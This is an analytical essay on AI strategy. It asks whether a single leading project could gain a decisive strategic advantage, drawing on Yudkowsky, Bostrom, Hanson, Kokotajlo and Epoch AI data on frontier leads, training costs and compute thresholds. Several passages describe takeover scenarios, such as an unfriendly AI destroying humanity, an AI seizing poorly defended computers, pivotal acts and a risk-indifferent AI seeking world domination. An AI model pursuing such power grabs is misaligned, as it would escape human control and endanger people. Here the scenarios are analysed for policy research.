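Whether one mistaken actor can end the experiment was already the main question in Yudkowsky's division of strategies into local, majoritarian and unanimous ones. He did not choose between them by counting projects. He asked what a single unfriendly AI could do and whether friendly AIs could stop it, where "friendly" means that an AI's goals are good for humanity. His chapter works through four combinations:

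| One unfriendly AI | Friendly AIs | Strategy that could work |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot cause a global catastrophe alone | A majority of them can protect people from a few unfriendly ones | Majoritarian |
| Cannot cause a global catastrophe alone | Even one, with the help of human institutions, can hold off the rest | Local, and fairly easy |
| Can destroy humanity if it is first | The first one can prevent or defeat later unfriendly ones | Local, but very difficult |
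| Can destroy humanity even if friendly ones exist | None can stop people from building more AIs | Unanimous |

A majoritarian strategy resembles ordinary regulation. Yudkowsky imagined laws that made researchers report how they kept their AIs friendly, or that punished them if their AIs did damage. Some people would break the rules or make mistakes, but the friendly majority of AIs could handle the consequences. He compared this to civilisation before nuclear and biological weapons, when defectors could do harm but not cause a global catastrophe.

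The third combination, the one he planned for, is the first-mover effect. In this case, the number of people who could build an AI later doesn't matter, because the first AI will deal with them. Rivals matter only during the race, as in Armstrong et al.'s model.

In the last combination, Yudkowsky thought humanity was doomed. He compared it to dealing cards from a deck, which eventually turns up the ace of clubs. Dewey's formula expresses the same idea with a probability for each card. Yudkowsky added that building AIs with deliberately limited abilities would not help if they could neither defeat unlimited AIs nor prevent people from building them. He thought this combination unlikely, because it would require an AI to be powerful enough to destroy humanity but no AI to be powerful enough to stop the next one.

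He also regarded the power of a single defector as a natural feature of the technology that people could not change. That seems too strong, because the damage one person can do with a dangerous virus depends partly on vaccines, surveillance and hospitals, all of which people can improve. But a government cannot assume it will have these defences just because it has regulated most developers.

### Can the leaders protect everyone?

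The usual reply to Dewey's arithmetic relies on the difference between Yudkowsky's third and fourth combinations. If the leaders reach advanced AI first, they might use it to defend against everyone who comes later, and the 300th project would then add little or no risk. Dewey's own strategies of a sovereign AI and an AI-empowered project depend on a defense like this.

The defence would have to be extremely good. Suppose 300 projects each have a 1% yearly risk of causing a catastrophe, and three leaders can block 90% of the catastrophes the other 297 would cause. The chance of surviving ten years is still only about 4%. If the leaders block 99%, it is about 55%. Even a perfect defence leaves it at 74%, because this calculation includes no protection from the leaders' own systems.

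A defence also has to be ready before the first latecomer crosses the danger threshold, so it depends on the leaders' margin over T rather than over one another. Two labs might be a week apart at the frontier and both be three years ahead of everyone else. In the race model, the one-week gap is dangerous, but the three-year lead could be long enough to prepare a defence, provided the leaders spend it on protection rather than racing.

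In a discussion of nanotechnology, the engineering of materials atom by atom, Yudkowsky wrote that offence usually requires less sophistication than the defence against it and has been ahead for most of history. People used guns centuries before they had bulletproof vests, and used smallpox as a weapon before they had a vaccine. He still expected a friendly superintelligence to help greatly against dangerous nanotechnology. The historical examples may not apply if the defender is far more intelligent than the attacker, but they do apply to a leader whose system is only a few months ahead of everyone else's.

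If defence fails, a strategy has to prevent every capable actor from causing a catastrophe. Yudkowsky warned that giving up a technology usually requires unanimous cooperation, whereas slowing it down requires a majority and speeding up a safer alternative may require only a local effort. Unanimity, which he thought impossible, is much easier to imagine if the training and deployment claims are true. If only three developers can train or run a system above the threshold, only those three have to agree, and they can watch one another. If forty can, a single developer that breaks the agreement could still cause a catastrophe, even if the other 39 keep it.

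## Few actors at the capability frontier

The frontier claim is easier to check than the other three because developers release many of their best models and outsiders can test them. Researchers can measure how many months a developer trails the best model, how many developers are within a chosen distance of it, and how long each leader stays ahead. These measures can support different conclusions. If four companies take turns releasing a slightly better model, one each month, all four stay within about three months of the best and none leads for more than a month. If one of them instead releases a better model every month while the other three stay two years behind, each model still leads for only a month, but the company never loses its lead.

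Both fields have few leaders. Only in the second could a company do much with its lead before a rival caught up.

### A lead long enough to use

Plans that relied on a first mover needed one leader, and that leader needed enough time. Suppose it takes *a* months to make a new system safe enough to use, *b* months to decide what to do with it and prepare, and *c* months to do it. If the nearest rival is *L* months behind, the plan can work only if

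L > a + b + c.

Bostrom gives the example of a developer that needs six more months to make its AI safe. That work alone would use up a six-month lead. The frontier claim would be true if only two developers were at the frontier, a month apart, but the leader could not finish a two-month plan before the other caught up.

The most demanding plans relied on a single world-changing act, which writers around MIRI came to call a pivotal act. They were the extreme form of Yudkowsky's local strategy. The leader would use its AI once to end the danger from everyone else's, for example by making it impossible for others to build one. The AI had to be powerful enough to do this and reliable enough for its makers to trust it. The makers had to recognise that they had such a system, agree to use it, and finish before a government or a thief took it from them. Meanwhile the runner-up had to remain unable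 to cause the catastrophe that the act was meant to prevent, so the plan could work with any number of projects far behind the leader but not with even one close behind.

### Lead time against takeoff speed

According to Grace's summary of the relevant chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom thought a project would gain a decisive strategic advantage if its capability was far enough ahead of everyone else's. That gap depends on how early the project starts and how fast capability then grows. He found that leaders in past technology races were typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next project. A lead of that size matters little if the rise to superintelligence takes decades, but if it takes days, the leader will probably finish before the follower begins.

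A simple formula, which is an illustration and not Bostrom's own, shows why speed matters so much. If capability doubles every *d* months and the leader is *L* months ahead, the leader is 2^(L/d) times as capable as the follower. For a six-month lead, this gives:

| Capability doubles every | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|
| Year | 1.4 times |
| Three months | 4 times |
| Month | 64 times |
| Week | 67 million times |

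Bostrom also considered a follower that starts its own takeoff before the leader has finished. If growth accelerates, a follower that started only slightly later may still be far behind when the leader reaches superintelligence. The gap could also depend on how quickly ideas spread, whether a government regulates the winner or seizes its gains, and how easy it is to stay ahead.

Bostrom described a "crossover", after which an AI's further improvement comes mainly from its own work. Grace herself observed that before this point, most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving at a similar rate. The table therefore applies best after the crossover, and a leader may have only a modest lead when it gets there.

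Larks, another commenter on the summary, questioned Bostrom's claim that a rival watching the leader closely might still need months to change its approach. Larks asked why the rival wouldn't simply run the leader's code if it could get it. A later reply pointed out that the code might depend on the leader's hardware, and that the rival might take a while to accept that its own approach was losing. Neither obstacle seems likely to delay a capable government for long once it has stolen a finished system, so a lead in capability is worth much less to a project with poor security.

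Bostrom expected non-AI routes to superintelligence to need a big project, but he thought a small team might put together the last pieces of an AI if the necessary insights accumulated in published research. A strategist who watched only the best-funded laboratories could then miss the eventual winner and undercount the projects in contention.

Bostrom thought a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to use a decisive advantage to form a "singleton", a single decision-making agency able to solve all major global coordination problems. Larks connected this to attitudes to risk. In 1945, the United States would probably not have accepted a 50% chance of its own destruction in a bid for world domination, but an AI indifferent to risk might have.

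Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. By the formula above, a team six months ahead of everyone would have that advantage only if productivity doubled about every two weeks. A commenter, diegocaleiro, objected that the team would not have to outproduce the whole world, since it could overpower a smaller target, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, or grow by stealing. Christiano replied that even a 1,000-fold increase would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought that AI seemed better suited to production than to war, so a dominant firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to get away with theft.

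He did allow for one route to sudden dominance. If AI research capacity abruptly became the world's most valuable resource, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might suddenly hold 90%. He considered this unlikely, partly because investors and governments might anticipate it.

### Could one firm pull away?

Hanson doubted that any firm could get far ahead by improving its own tools. In a post that opens *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), he imagined a company called UberTool, which uses its tools to make better tools and keeps the main improvements to itself. It plans to emerge with costs low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. He wrote that tools sometimes improve one another rapidly, but that these bursts usually end soon, and that no more than three in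 human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, years before most people had heard of them. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Its tools had not made it radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have helped the team much, because most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate from a large community of builders and users. If AI is like this, many firms will contribute to its progress and each will depend on the others.

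Hanson also listed factors that affect how far ahead the best competitor gets. The gap grows if past wins help a firm win again, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. It shrinks if firms need inputs from one another or can copy one another's work. With more competitors, the best one tends to be closer to the second best but further ahead of the average. So a crowded field could have a very small lead at the top and many projects far behind.

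Yudkowsky accepted these factors after Hanson reworded part of the post, but he gave most weight to cumulative advantage and a factor he added, "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its further work. He thought these two factors explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. Engelbart's engineers got better tools from each round of improvement but kept the same brains. An AI that improved its own design would be a better designer in the next round. It might also seize poorly defended computers on the internet and defend them against other AIs. Hanson replied that he did not see why AIs would have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

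They disagreed about whether an AI project can make most of the important improvements itself or must keep drawing on the wider economy. The record of commercial AI so far cannot settle this, because Yudkowsky's mechanism only becomes dominant once AIs do most of the design work. But the record does show how big a lead a project might have at that point. The size of the lead matters because his argument for a first-mover advantage is much weaker if the follower crosses the same threshold a week later.

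### A slower takeoff

Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that one project might gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) even without a sudden jump. He imagined a soft takeoff, something like the Industrial Revolution but ten to a hundred times faster. He thought that from the Industrial Revolution onwards, a thirty-year technological lead would have been enough to take over the world, so in a soft takeoff a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough. Leads of that length were already reasonably common, and he thought a company might keep one for the few years of the takeoff by hoarding its discoveries. He later retracted a central step of this argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021).

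He mistook a lead in ideas for a lead in time. Suppose a leader has 300 ideas that its rivals lack, and the rivals discover 100 ideas a year. They need three years to catch up. If research speeds up tenfold, they discover 1,000 a year and catch up in less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 3,000 ideas that its rivals lack.

The argument would hold if every project kept all its discoveries secret. The projects would then be like identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car is always three seconds behind. Kokotajlo thought it more realistic that the leader would get perhaps 90% of its new ideas from public discoveries, which also help its rivals. Those discoveries act like a strong wind pushing both cars, so the first gets only slightly further ahead in distance and its lead in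 time shrinks dramatically.

A commenter asked whether the ability to dominate should depend on the lead in ideas rather than time, and Kokotajlo conceded that this might be a better model. This makes no difference in the example above, because thirty years of progress at the old rate is 3,000 ideas, so a leader with only 300 is equally far short on both measures.

He did not give up the conclusion altogether. If a single corporation did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, he thought that would probably be enough. He also noted that Christiano considered a decisive advantage plausible for a major nation, if not for a company. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, later had a national lead in mind when he wrote about a government AI project. A company might also gain a decisive advantage by taking control of its government,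 for instance through lobbying, which would require much less power than defeating it in a war. A first mover might therefore still gain a decisive advantage in a gradual takeoff, but each of these routes depends on an unusual concentration of research or political power, and a lead of a few months is not sufficient.

### What the surveys counted

Strategists had little evidence on the number of projects when they made most of these arguments. A 2017 survey by Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, found 45 AGI research projects in 30 countries. A 2020 update by McKenna Fitzgerald, Aaron Boddy and Baum found 72 in 37 countries. The increase may be partly due to a more thorough search.

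These numbers refute the idea that only a handful of organisations were trying to build AGI, but they do not refute the claim that few were at the capability frontier, because the surveys did not measure capability. Baum recorded such things as each project's country, type of institution, goals, size and attention to safety. A small academic group and a company with hundreds of researchers each counted as one project, so the total of 72 does not show how many projects were leading.

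A project's size was a poor guide to its capability. The three largest projects in Baum's survey were DeepMind, OpenAI and the Human Brain Project, an academic effort based in Switzerland. The first two went on to lead the field, but the third has played no part in the race to build the best language models. Because Baum worked from public information, the survey also could not have found the kind of small, well-hidden team that worried Bostrom. And in 2017 there was no common test to show how many months the best project was ahead of the second best.

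### Who has led since GPT-4

Much better measurements exist for language models released since 2023. In July 2026, Epoch AI published an analysis of how long each model had held first place on its capabilities index, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it on 29 February 2024. Seventeen models led between then and June 2026, with a median lead of about seven weeks. The longest, by OpenAI's o1, was 98 days.

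The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* offers two readings of this. GPT-4 may have been an outlier that rivals took unusually long to match, or competition may have become much fiercer since. Both could be true. The article also describes the lead as having changed hands 17 times, which is correct for models but not for companies, because OpenAI often overtook itself. A later table from Epoch AI, which lists scores and release dates, makes it possible to work out how long each company led:

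| Leading developer | Period | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2023 to February 2024 | 352 |
| Anthropic | February to April 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | April to June 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | June to September 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | September 2024 to March 2025 | 200 |
| Google DeepMind | March to April 2025 | 16 |
| OpenAI | April to November 2025 | 216 |
| Google DeepMind | November to December 2025 | 23 |
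| OpenAI | December 2025 to June 2026 | 180 |
| Anthropic | From June 2026 | At least 54 |

The lead changed companies nine times, and only three companies ever held it. OpenAI held it three times for six to seven months each, which looks much more like dominance by one project than the seven-week median does.

But the *L* in the inequality is how far ahead the leader is, and OpenAI's long runs in first place show only that it kept a small lead for a long time. On 5 February 2026, in the middle of its most recent run, OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, which scored 156.2, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 155.0. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the 1.2-point difference equals about a month of progress. In October 2025, during the longest of the three runs, OpenAI was about three months ahead of the next company.

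GPT-4's year-long lead is the only one in the table that might have been long enough for a first-mover plan, but GPT-4 was nowhere near capable of carrying one out. Strategists needed a long lead to coincide with the dangerous capability, and so far leads have become shorter since GPT-4's.

The order at the top is also uncertain. In the July analysis, GPT-5.5 Pro still led Claude Fable 5 by 161.3 points to 161.0. In the later table, Claude Fable 5 leads by 162.5 to 161.7, because Epoch AI recalculates the index as it adds benchmarks and models. Epoch AI counts any increase as a change of leader, despite the index's wide margins of error, and says a stricter rule would moderately lengthen several of the leads.

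The number of companies near the top depends on how far behind the best score a company can be and still count. Among models released by 2 August 2026, only Anthropic's and OpenAI's are within three months of the best score, with points converted into months at the 14-point rate. The Chinese companies Moonshot and Alibaba are within six months, and Google, DeepSeek, Meta and xAI are within eight months, bringing the total to eight developers. Google held first place as recently as December, so a list of frontier developers can go out of date within a year even if the number of developers on it stays about the same.

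The conversion from points to months is rough. Open-weight models, for example, lag by four months and by an average of 8 points in Epoch AI's figures, but 8 points would be nearly seven months at the trend rate. Still, the current gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is less than a point, or about three weeks, and no reasonable conversion would make it long. For a three-week lead to give one of them Christiano's 10,000-fold advantage, productivity would have to double roughly every day and a half.

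More recent results also show a close race. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first on its index of coding agents, with 62 points each. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 54.

The leaders are more concentrated by country than by company. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that American developers had made every frontier model since 2023, and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. A plan that treated the United States as one project would therefore have had a longer lead, but only if American companies, which mostly compete, pooled what they knew.

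### Models that outsiders cannot test

These figures cover only models that outsiders have been able to test, and a company's best system may be unreleased. Epoch AI scores a model only when it has results from at least four benchmarks, and an unreleased system may never have that many. Epoch's July data list two unreleased systems without scores, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician.

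Release dates can mislead. Epoch AI's table lists OpenAI's o3 as released on 16 April 2025 but published on 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced it. Google DeepMind's 16 days in first place fell between those dates. If o3 was already as good in December as it was in April, Google DeepMind did not lead during those 16 days, and OpenAI led from September 2024 until November 2025.

Models can also have effects before their release. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Anthropic's partners used Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix software vulnerabilities before the model was public. In June 2026, 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that AI is finding vulnerabilities at scale. An actor who wanted to exploit such flaws could have done considerable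 damage with a few months of exclusive access.

What matters for a first-mover plan is whether the leader holds its models back for longer than its rivals do. If a leader keeps each model private for *h₁* months and the runner-up for *h₂*, then

true lead = public lead + h₁ − h₂.

If the leader and the runner-up both wait three months before releasing a model, the public sees the frontier three months late, but the gap between their releases matches the leader's actual lead. If the leader waits eight months and the runner-up waits two, a one-month gap between releases means the leader is actually seven months ahead.

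A company that had hidden a long lead would probably reveal it when it released a model. At the trend rate, a model a year ahead of its rivals would beat the previous record by about 14 points. Since the start of 2025, the largest jump between records in Epoch AI's table has been 3.2 points, or less than three months of progress. Secrecy also has disadvantages. Kokotajlo listed lost revenue among the factors that shorten a lead, and noted that a project known to be ahead attracts talent and investment more easily.

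This evidence makes it unlikely that any of the leading companies hid a very long lead and then released the results. It doesn't rule out that a company keeps its best system for internal research and sells a weaker one, because its public scores would look ordinary. If the better system sped up the company's research, the company's lead could grow without changing the rankings, and outsiders would need access to its internal models to find out.

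## Few actors able to train a dangerous system

A developer can trail the best models by years and still be able to train a dangerous one, because the danger threshold X is fixed and the cost of reaching a fixed level of AI performance tends to fall quickly. In 2017, training a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000. By 2021 it cost $5. A laboratory that led the field in 2017 might have kept its lead through 2021, but by then almost anyone could afford to match its 2017 result.

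### Two effects of cheaper training

Pilz and colleagues, who cite these prices, explain the fall with a model that has two steps. An actor invests *i* dollars in computing. The money buys a number of operations, and training turns the operations into performance *p*, such as accuracy on a test:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here f_h is hardware price performance, which rises as chips get faster or cheaper, and f_a is algorithmic efficiency, which rises as researchers find methods that need fewer operations. Between 2006 and 2021, the number of operations a dollar could buy on AI chips doubled about every two years. In image recognition, better methods halved the operations needed for a given accuracy about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. The first trend cuts costs by a factor of 1.4 a year and the second by 2.5. Together they cut costs by a factor of about 3.6 a year, which is close to the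 3.8 in the ImageNet prices.

Any improvement in f_a or f_h has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can afford it. This enlarges T, the set of actors able to train a system above X. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance, so the biggest spenders can also train better systems. F, the set of actors at the frontier, can therefore stay as small as it was.

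An invented example shows how much the two sets can come to differ. Suppose a system with capability X costs $400 million to train today, and the cost falls by 75% each year. Two actors can each spend $1 billion on a training run, five can spend $300 million, twenty $30 million and two hundred $3 million.

| Year | Cost of training X | Actors able to pay it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $400 million | 2 |
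| 1 | $100 million | 7 |
| 2 | $25 million | 27 |
| 3 | $6.25 million | 27 |
| 4 | $1.6 million | 227 |

The two richest actors are ahead in every row. If costs fall by a factor *g* each year, an actor with budget B₂ can match what a richer actor with budget B₁ achieved after

log(B₁/B₂) / log(g) years.

The delay is ten months for the five actors with $300 million, two and a half years for the twenty, and a little over four years for the two hundred. These delays stay constant as long as the budgets and *g* do. Someone who tested only the best models would find the same two leaders with the same ten-month lead every year, and would not see that T had grown from 2 to 227.

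The growth is also uneven because budgets are clustered. Between the second and third years, the cost of X falls by three quarters, but no new actor can afford it. A strategist who looked only at that year could easily conclude that the spread had stopped.

Pilz and colleagues first assume constant budgets, then drop the assumption because the leaders have been spending far more each year. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, spending on large training runs has grown 2.4-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure, including the cost of serving customers, at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. Such growth widens the leaders' margin but removes nobody from T. If the price of a frontier run rises 2.4-fold a year while the price of X falls fourfold, the ratio between them grows almost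 tenfold a year. The rising price of a frontier run is therefore a poor reason to think that only the largest developers could train something dangerous.

The leaders' margin can also disappear. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and after that, more spending could hardly improve them. When leaders reach such a ceiling, cheaper training helps only the followers, who catch up, so F and T grow together.

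### Copying GPT-2 and GPT-3

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. It published the design and training method but held back the full version for fear of misuse. By August two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had trained and released their own version, using cloud computing that they estimated cost about $50,000. OpenAI released the full version in November. Gokaslan later said that a high-school student with enough money could do the same using training code that the chip company NVIDIA had since published.

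GPT-3, published in May 2020, had more than a hundred times as many parameters and was much harder to copy. Ben Cottier traced what happened next in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies of nine models. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, after seven months. The first successful attempt to replicate GPT-3 itself took 23 months and came from Meta, which called its model OPT-175B. Cottier's estimates for the two projects, with 90% confidence intervals, are:

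| | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing cost of the final training run | $12 million (5–33) | $1.7 million (1.5–2.3) |
| Computing cost including trials and failures | $49 million (15–130) | $6 million (4–10) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

The 23 months overstate how long OpenAI was almost alone. Cottier found nine models of GPT-3's type that other developers had trained before OPT-175B, most of them as steps in their own research rather than as copies of GPT-3. Cottier also estimated that DeepMind could have published its work on Gopher nine months earlier than it did, so for much of 2021 an outsider counting the actors able to train such a model would have missed one of the strongest.

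But all these developers were well funded. As of late 2022, Cottier was 85% confident that every publicly known model of this type came from a company that specialised in machine learning and had more than $10 million, or from such a company working with a university or a state body. The volunteers of EleutherAI, an independent research collective, had tried and failed to replicate GPT-3, even though a cloud firm gave them free computing. Their largest model had 20 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion.

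Computing was the main obstacle. Over a whole project, it cost about 16 times as much as salaries, with an interval of 3 to 81. Skill was the second obstacle, and money could partly replace it. A team with about $2 million for computing would have needed staff and hardware that only the top three to seven laboratories had. With about $10 million, it could have made more mistakes, and about four people with a combined two years of experience with large language models would have been enough.

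The training claim was wrong for GPT-2 within six months, but at GPT-3's level it was still roughly right after two years. Strategists who relied on it in 2020 or 2021 had some evidence for it, but mostly about who could pay for chips, and the price was falling.

### How fast the price falls

Estimates of how quickly the cost of matching GPT-3 fell vary widely. Cottier puts the original run at $12 million, but Pilz and colleagues cite another estimate of at least $4.6 million. At $4.6 million, Meta's copy would be less than three times cheaper instead of seven times. They also report that the company Mosaic claimed to match GPT-3's performance after two years for a tenth of the price.

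Mosaic's claim and Meta's project are compatible because they concern different tasks. Meta rebuilt an old design, so it gained from newer chips, which could be up to six times as efficient, but little from better methods. By 2022 researchers had learned that models like GPT-3 were too big for the amount of text they were trained on. Cottier estimated that a better balance between size and text would cut the cost of an equivalent model by a further factor of three. That would reduce Meta's $1.7 million to a little under $600,000, close to Mosaic's figure. The cost of an exact copy therefore overestimates the cost of matching the original's ability.

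The table converts these figures into yearly rates and applies each rate to the invented example. The last column shows how long it would be until an actor with $3 million could train X. The two rows for image-recognition methods include the usual hardware gains.

| Basis for the rate | Cost falls each year by a factor of | Years until $3 million is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's copy, if GPT-3 cost $4.6 million | 1.6 | 9.8 |
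| Image-recognition methods, 2012–2019 | 2.4 | 5.5 |
| Meta's copy, if GPT-3 cost $12 million | 2.7 | 5.0 |
| Mosaic's claim about GPT-3 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| Image-recognition methods, 2012–2022 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| ImageNet prices, 2017–2021 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| GPT-3 at $12 million, against Meta's hardware and a better balance | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Society has almost a decade at the slowest rate and just over three years at the fastest. Even the two studies of image-recognition methods disagree. The study ending in 2019 implies that the operations needed halved about every 15 months, while the one extending to 2022 found that they halved every nine months.

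The rate may also depend on how new the method is. A commenter on LessWrong, a discussion site where Bergal also posted her 2020 essay, suggested that a result from a new algorithm probably gets much cheaper within a year, because nobody has found the shortcuts yet. The commenter thought this might take a couple of years for a result that a familiar algorithm can only just achieve on the world's biggest cluster. If that is right, a danger from a new idea would spread faster than one from size alone.

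None of these measurements goes beyond 2022, and they cover image classifiers and one generation of language models. The cost of a dangerous capability could fall at a different rate, but the measurements make it hard to believe that it would stay the same.

### How many large models there are

Other evidence comes from counting the models trained with at least a given amount of compute. Epoch AI calls a model "frontier" if it was among the five largest by training compute when it came out, so the frontier by this definition always stays small. It calls a model "large-scale" if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP, which is also the minimum in Cottier's definition of a model like GPT-3. According to Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models*, five models had passed that threshold by 2020, 32 by 2022 and 127 by 2024, with another 94 that probably had. By May 2025 there were at least 324 likely cases.

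GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. By June 2025 Epoch AI had found 33 such models and could not rule out another 22. Twelve developers made the 33 models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them, and the other nine developers include Mistral in France, Huawei in China and the Saudi oil company Aramco. Aramco, Huawei and Inflection are on the list only because of models within about 10% of the threshold. Epoch AI often had to estimate training compute from a model's test scores, and such estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so some developers near the threshold could be wrongly included or left out.

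Even an exact list would include only those who had trained such a model, while T includes everyone who could, so in that respect the list is a minimum. Epoch AI searched the releases of seven companies that it knew had enough hardware to train a model on this scale. One of them, Microsoft, has no model among the 33.

The total supply of computing limits how many models of a given size developers can train. In data that Kumar and Manning analysed, all the models released in 2023 together took about 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP. That would have been enough for 13 models at 10^25 FLOP, but developers made four. Kumar and Manning expect the computing used for AI to grow about fourfold a year. If the share that goes to training stays the same, the maximum number of models of any fixed size also grows about fourfold a year, even without better methods.

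Their median forecast for the number of models above 10^26 FLOP is 7 by the end of 2025, 24 by the end of 2026 and 81 by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 45 to 148 for 2028. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used another method and reached similar numbers, with about 30 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. Its pessimistic and optimistic scenarios for 2030 give 61 and 528. The number of new models within a factor of ten of the largest is projected to grow much more slowly, to about 11 a year in 2030.

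The agreement between the two forecasts is weak evidence because both extrapolate from the same Epoch AI database. Kumar and Manning also assumed that more developers would take part in the largest runs, so their forecast cannot be evidence for that. Both teams counted models rather than developers, and one developer can make many models. OpenAI alone made eight of the 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, so 81 models might come from twenty developers or from fifty.

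### Matching an old model is not the same as reaching X

Nobody thinks GPT-2 or GPT-3 could cause a global catastrophe. The record of who copied them shows how an ability spreads once somebody has it. It gives little evidence of how many actors could train a dangerous system, because that depends on how capable a system must be to be dangerous.

The June 2025 list shows how much the number of capable developers depends on the compute required. If X had required 10^25 FLOP, at least twelve developers would already have trained a model on the necessary scale. If it had required 10^26, only two of them, xAI and Anthropic, had a model that Epoch AI estimated to be that large, and Epoch labelled the Anthropic estimate speculative. A tenfold difference in the compute required is well within anyone's uncertainty about it.

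Developers who followed GPT-3 also knew that such a model could be built, an advantage that the first actor to reach X would lack. GPT-3 arrived perhaps eleven months earlier than people in the field would have expected. Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computing to build something similar, but in Cottier's judgement they did not know how useful it would be. Once a leader publicly demonstrates a dangerous capability, its rivals have that knowledge too.

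A follower may also match an old model on average without matching its dangerous ability. Pilz and colleagues distinguish performance, which rises smoothly with training, from capabilities, which may appear abruptly and are harder to predict. A model with GPT-4's overall score might be worse than GPT-4 at biology, or better if its makers trained it on more biology. In the second case, an actor could reach X while its model's general scores still looked harmless.

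### Rules that start at a number of operations

Two strategies depended on the training claim more than most. One was to regulate developers by how much computing they use in training. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The Biden administration set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP in its AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025, which the Trump administration abandoned that May.

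A threshold of this kind is useful because a developer can calculate how much computing a model will use before training it, and more computing generally means more capability. The threshold works as a guard against dangerous systems if few enough developers are above it for officials to supervise and nobody can reach X from below it.

As the counts grow, the first condition may no longer hold. Kumar and Manning warn that the number of models could strain the authorities and burden developers who pose little risk. They suggest lightening the duties for less risky models while hiring more staff, or excluding some models altogether. Epoch AI similarly concludes that regulators must either cope with many models or raise the threshold over time.

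Raising the threshold makes the second condition harder to meet, because better methods keep reducing the operations that X requires. Epoch AI puts GPT-4's training at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If the number of operations needed to match it halved every nine months, as in image recognition, a developer could have matched GPT-4 from below the European threshold after about ten months. By 2024, some models already scored higher than their training compute would suggest. DeepSeek-V2 took 10^24 FLOP to train, but its test scores were those predicted by Epoch AI's method for a model trained with 4.6 times as much. Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European threshold, and scored like a model well above it.

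In the invented example, suppose that hardware accounts for a factor of 1.4 in the yearly fourfold fall and better methods for a factor of 2.8. A regulator who sets the threshold at the number of operations needed to train X today would have to lower it by a factor of 2.8 every year to keep covering everyone who can train X. But the regulator's growing workload would give it a reason to raise the threshold.

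Kumar and Manning also examine thresholds that move with the frontier, such as one covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest. They forecast that this would keep the workload steady. If the same rule were applied to budgets in the example, it would cover the same seven actors every year, but miss 20 of the 27 who can train X in the second year and 220 of the 227 in the fourth. Whether this matters depends, as they recognise, on whether the risk comes from a model's absolute size or its size relative to the frontier. If X remains just as dangerous as the frontier advances, a moving threshold leaves out most of the actors who can train it.

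A more modest case for regulating the biggest developers remains. Pilz and colleagues expect these developers to encounter most dangerous capabilities first, so oversight of large training runs can address the most severe risks, "at least for a time". A government would learn of a new danger while few actors could reproduce it, and would need other measures in place before many could.

### Withholding the methods

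The other strategy was to slow the access effect by keeping methods secret. In the model above, everyone benefits equally from a better f_a, but in practice a leader can use a new method without telling anybody. OpenAI published GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019, but published almost none of these details for GPT-4 in 2023.

In the example, secrecy would have its greatest effect if outsiders never learned any further methods and gained only from cheaper hardware. The twenty actors with $30 million would then need seven and a half years to reach X instead of 22 months, and the two hundred with $3 million would need 14 years instead of three and a half.

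In practice, secrets do not last that long. Cottier estimated that if OpenAI had not published GPT-3 and the research behind it, somebody else would have made an equivalent discovery after six months, with a range of one to eighteen months. A steady six-month delay in learning new methods would set back every follower in the example by only about four and a half months. Pilz and colleagues add that methods leak and that employees take them to new companies.

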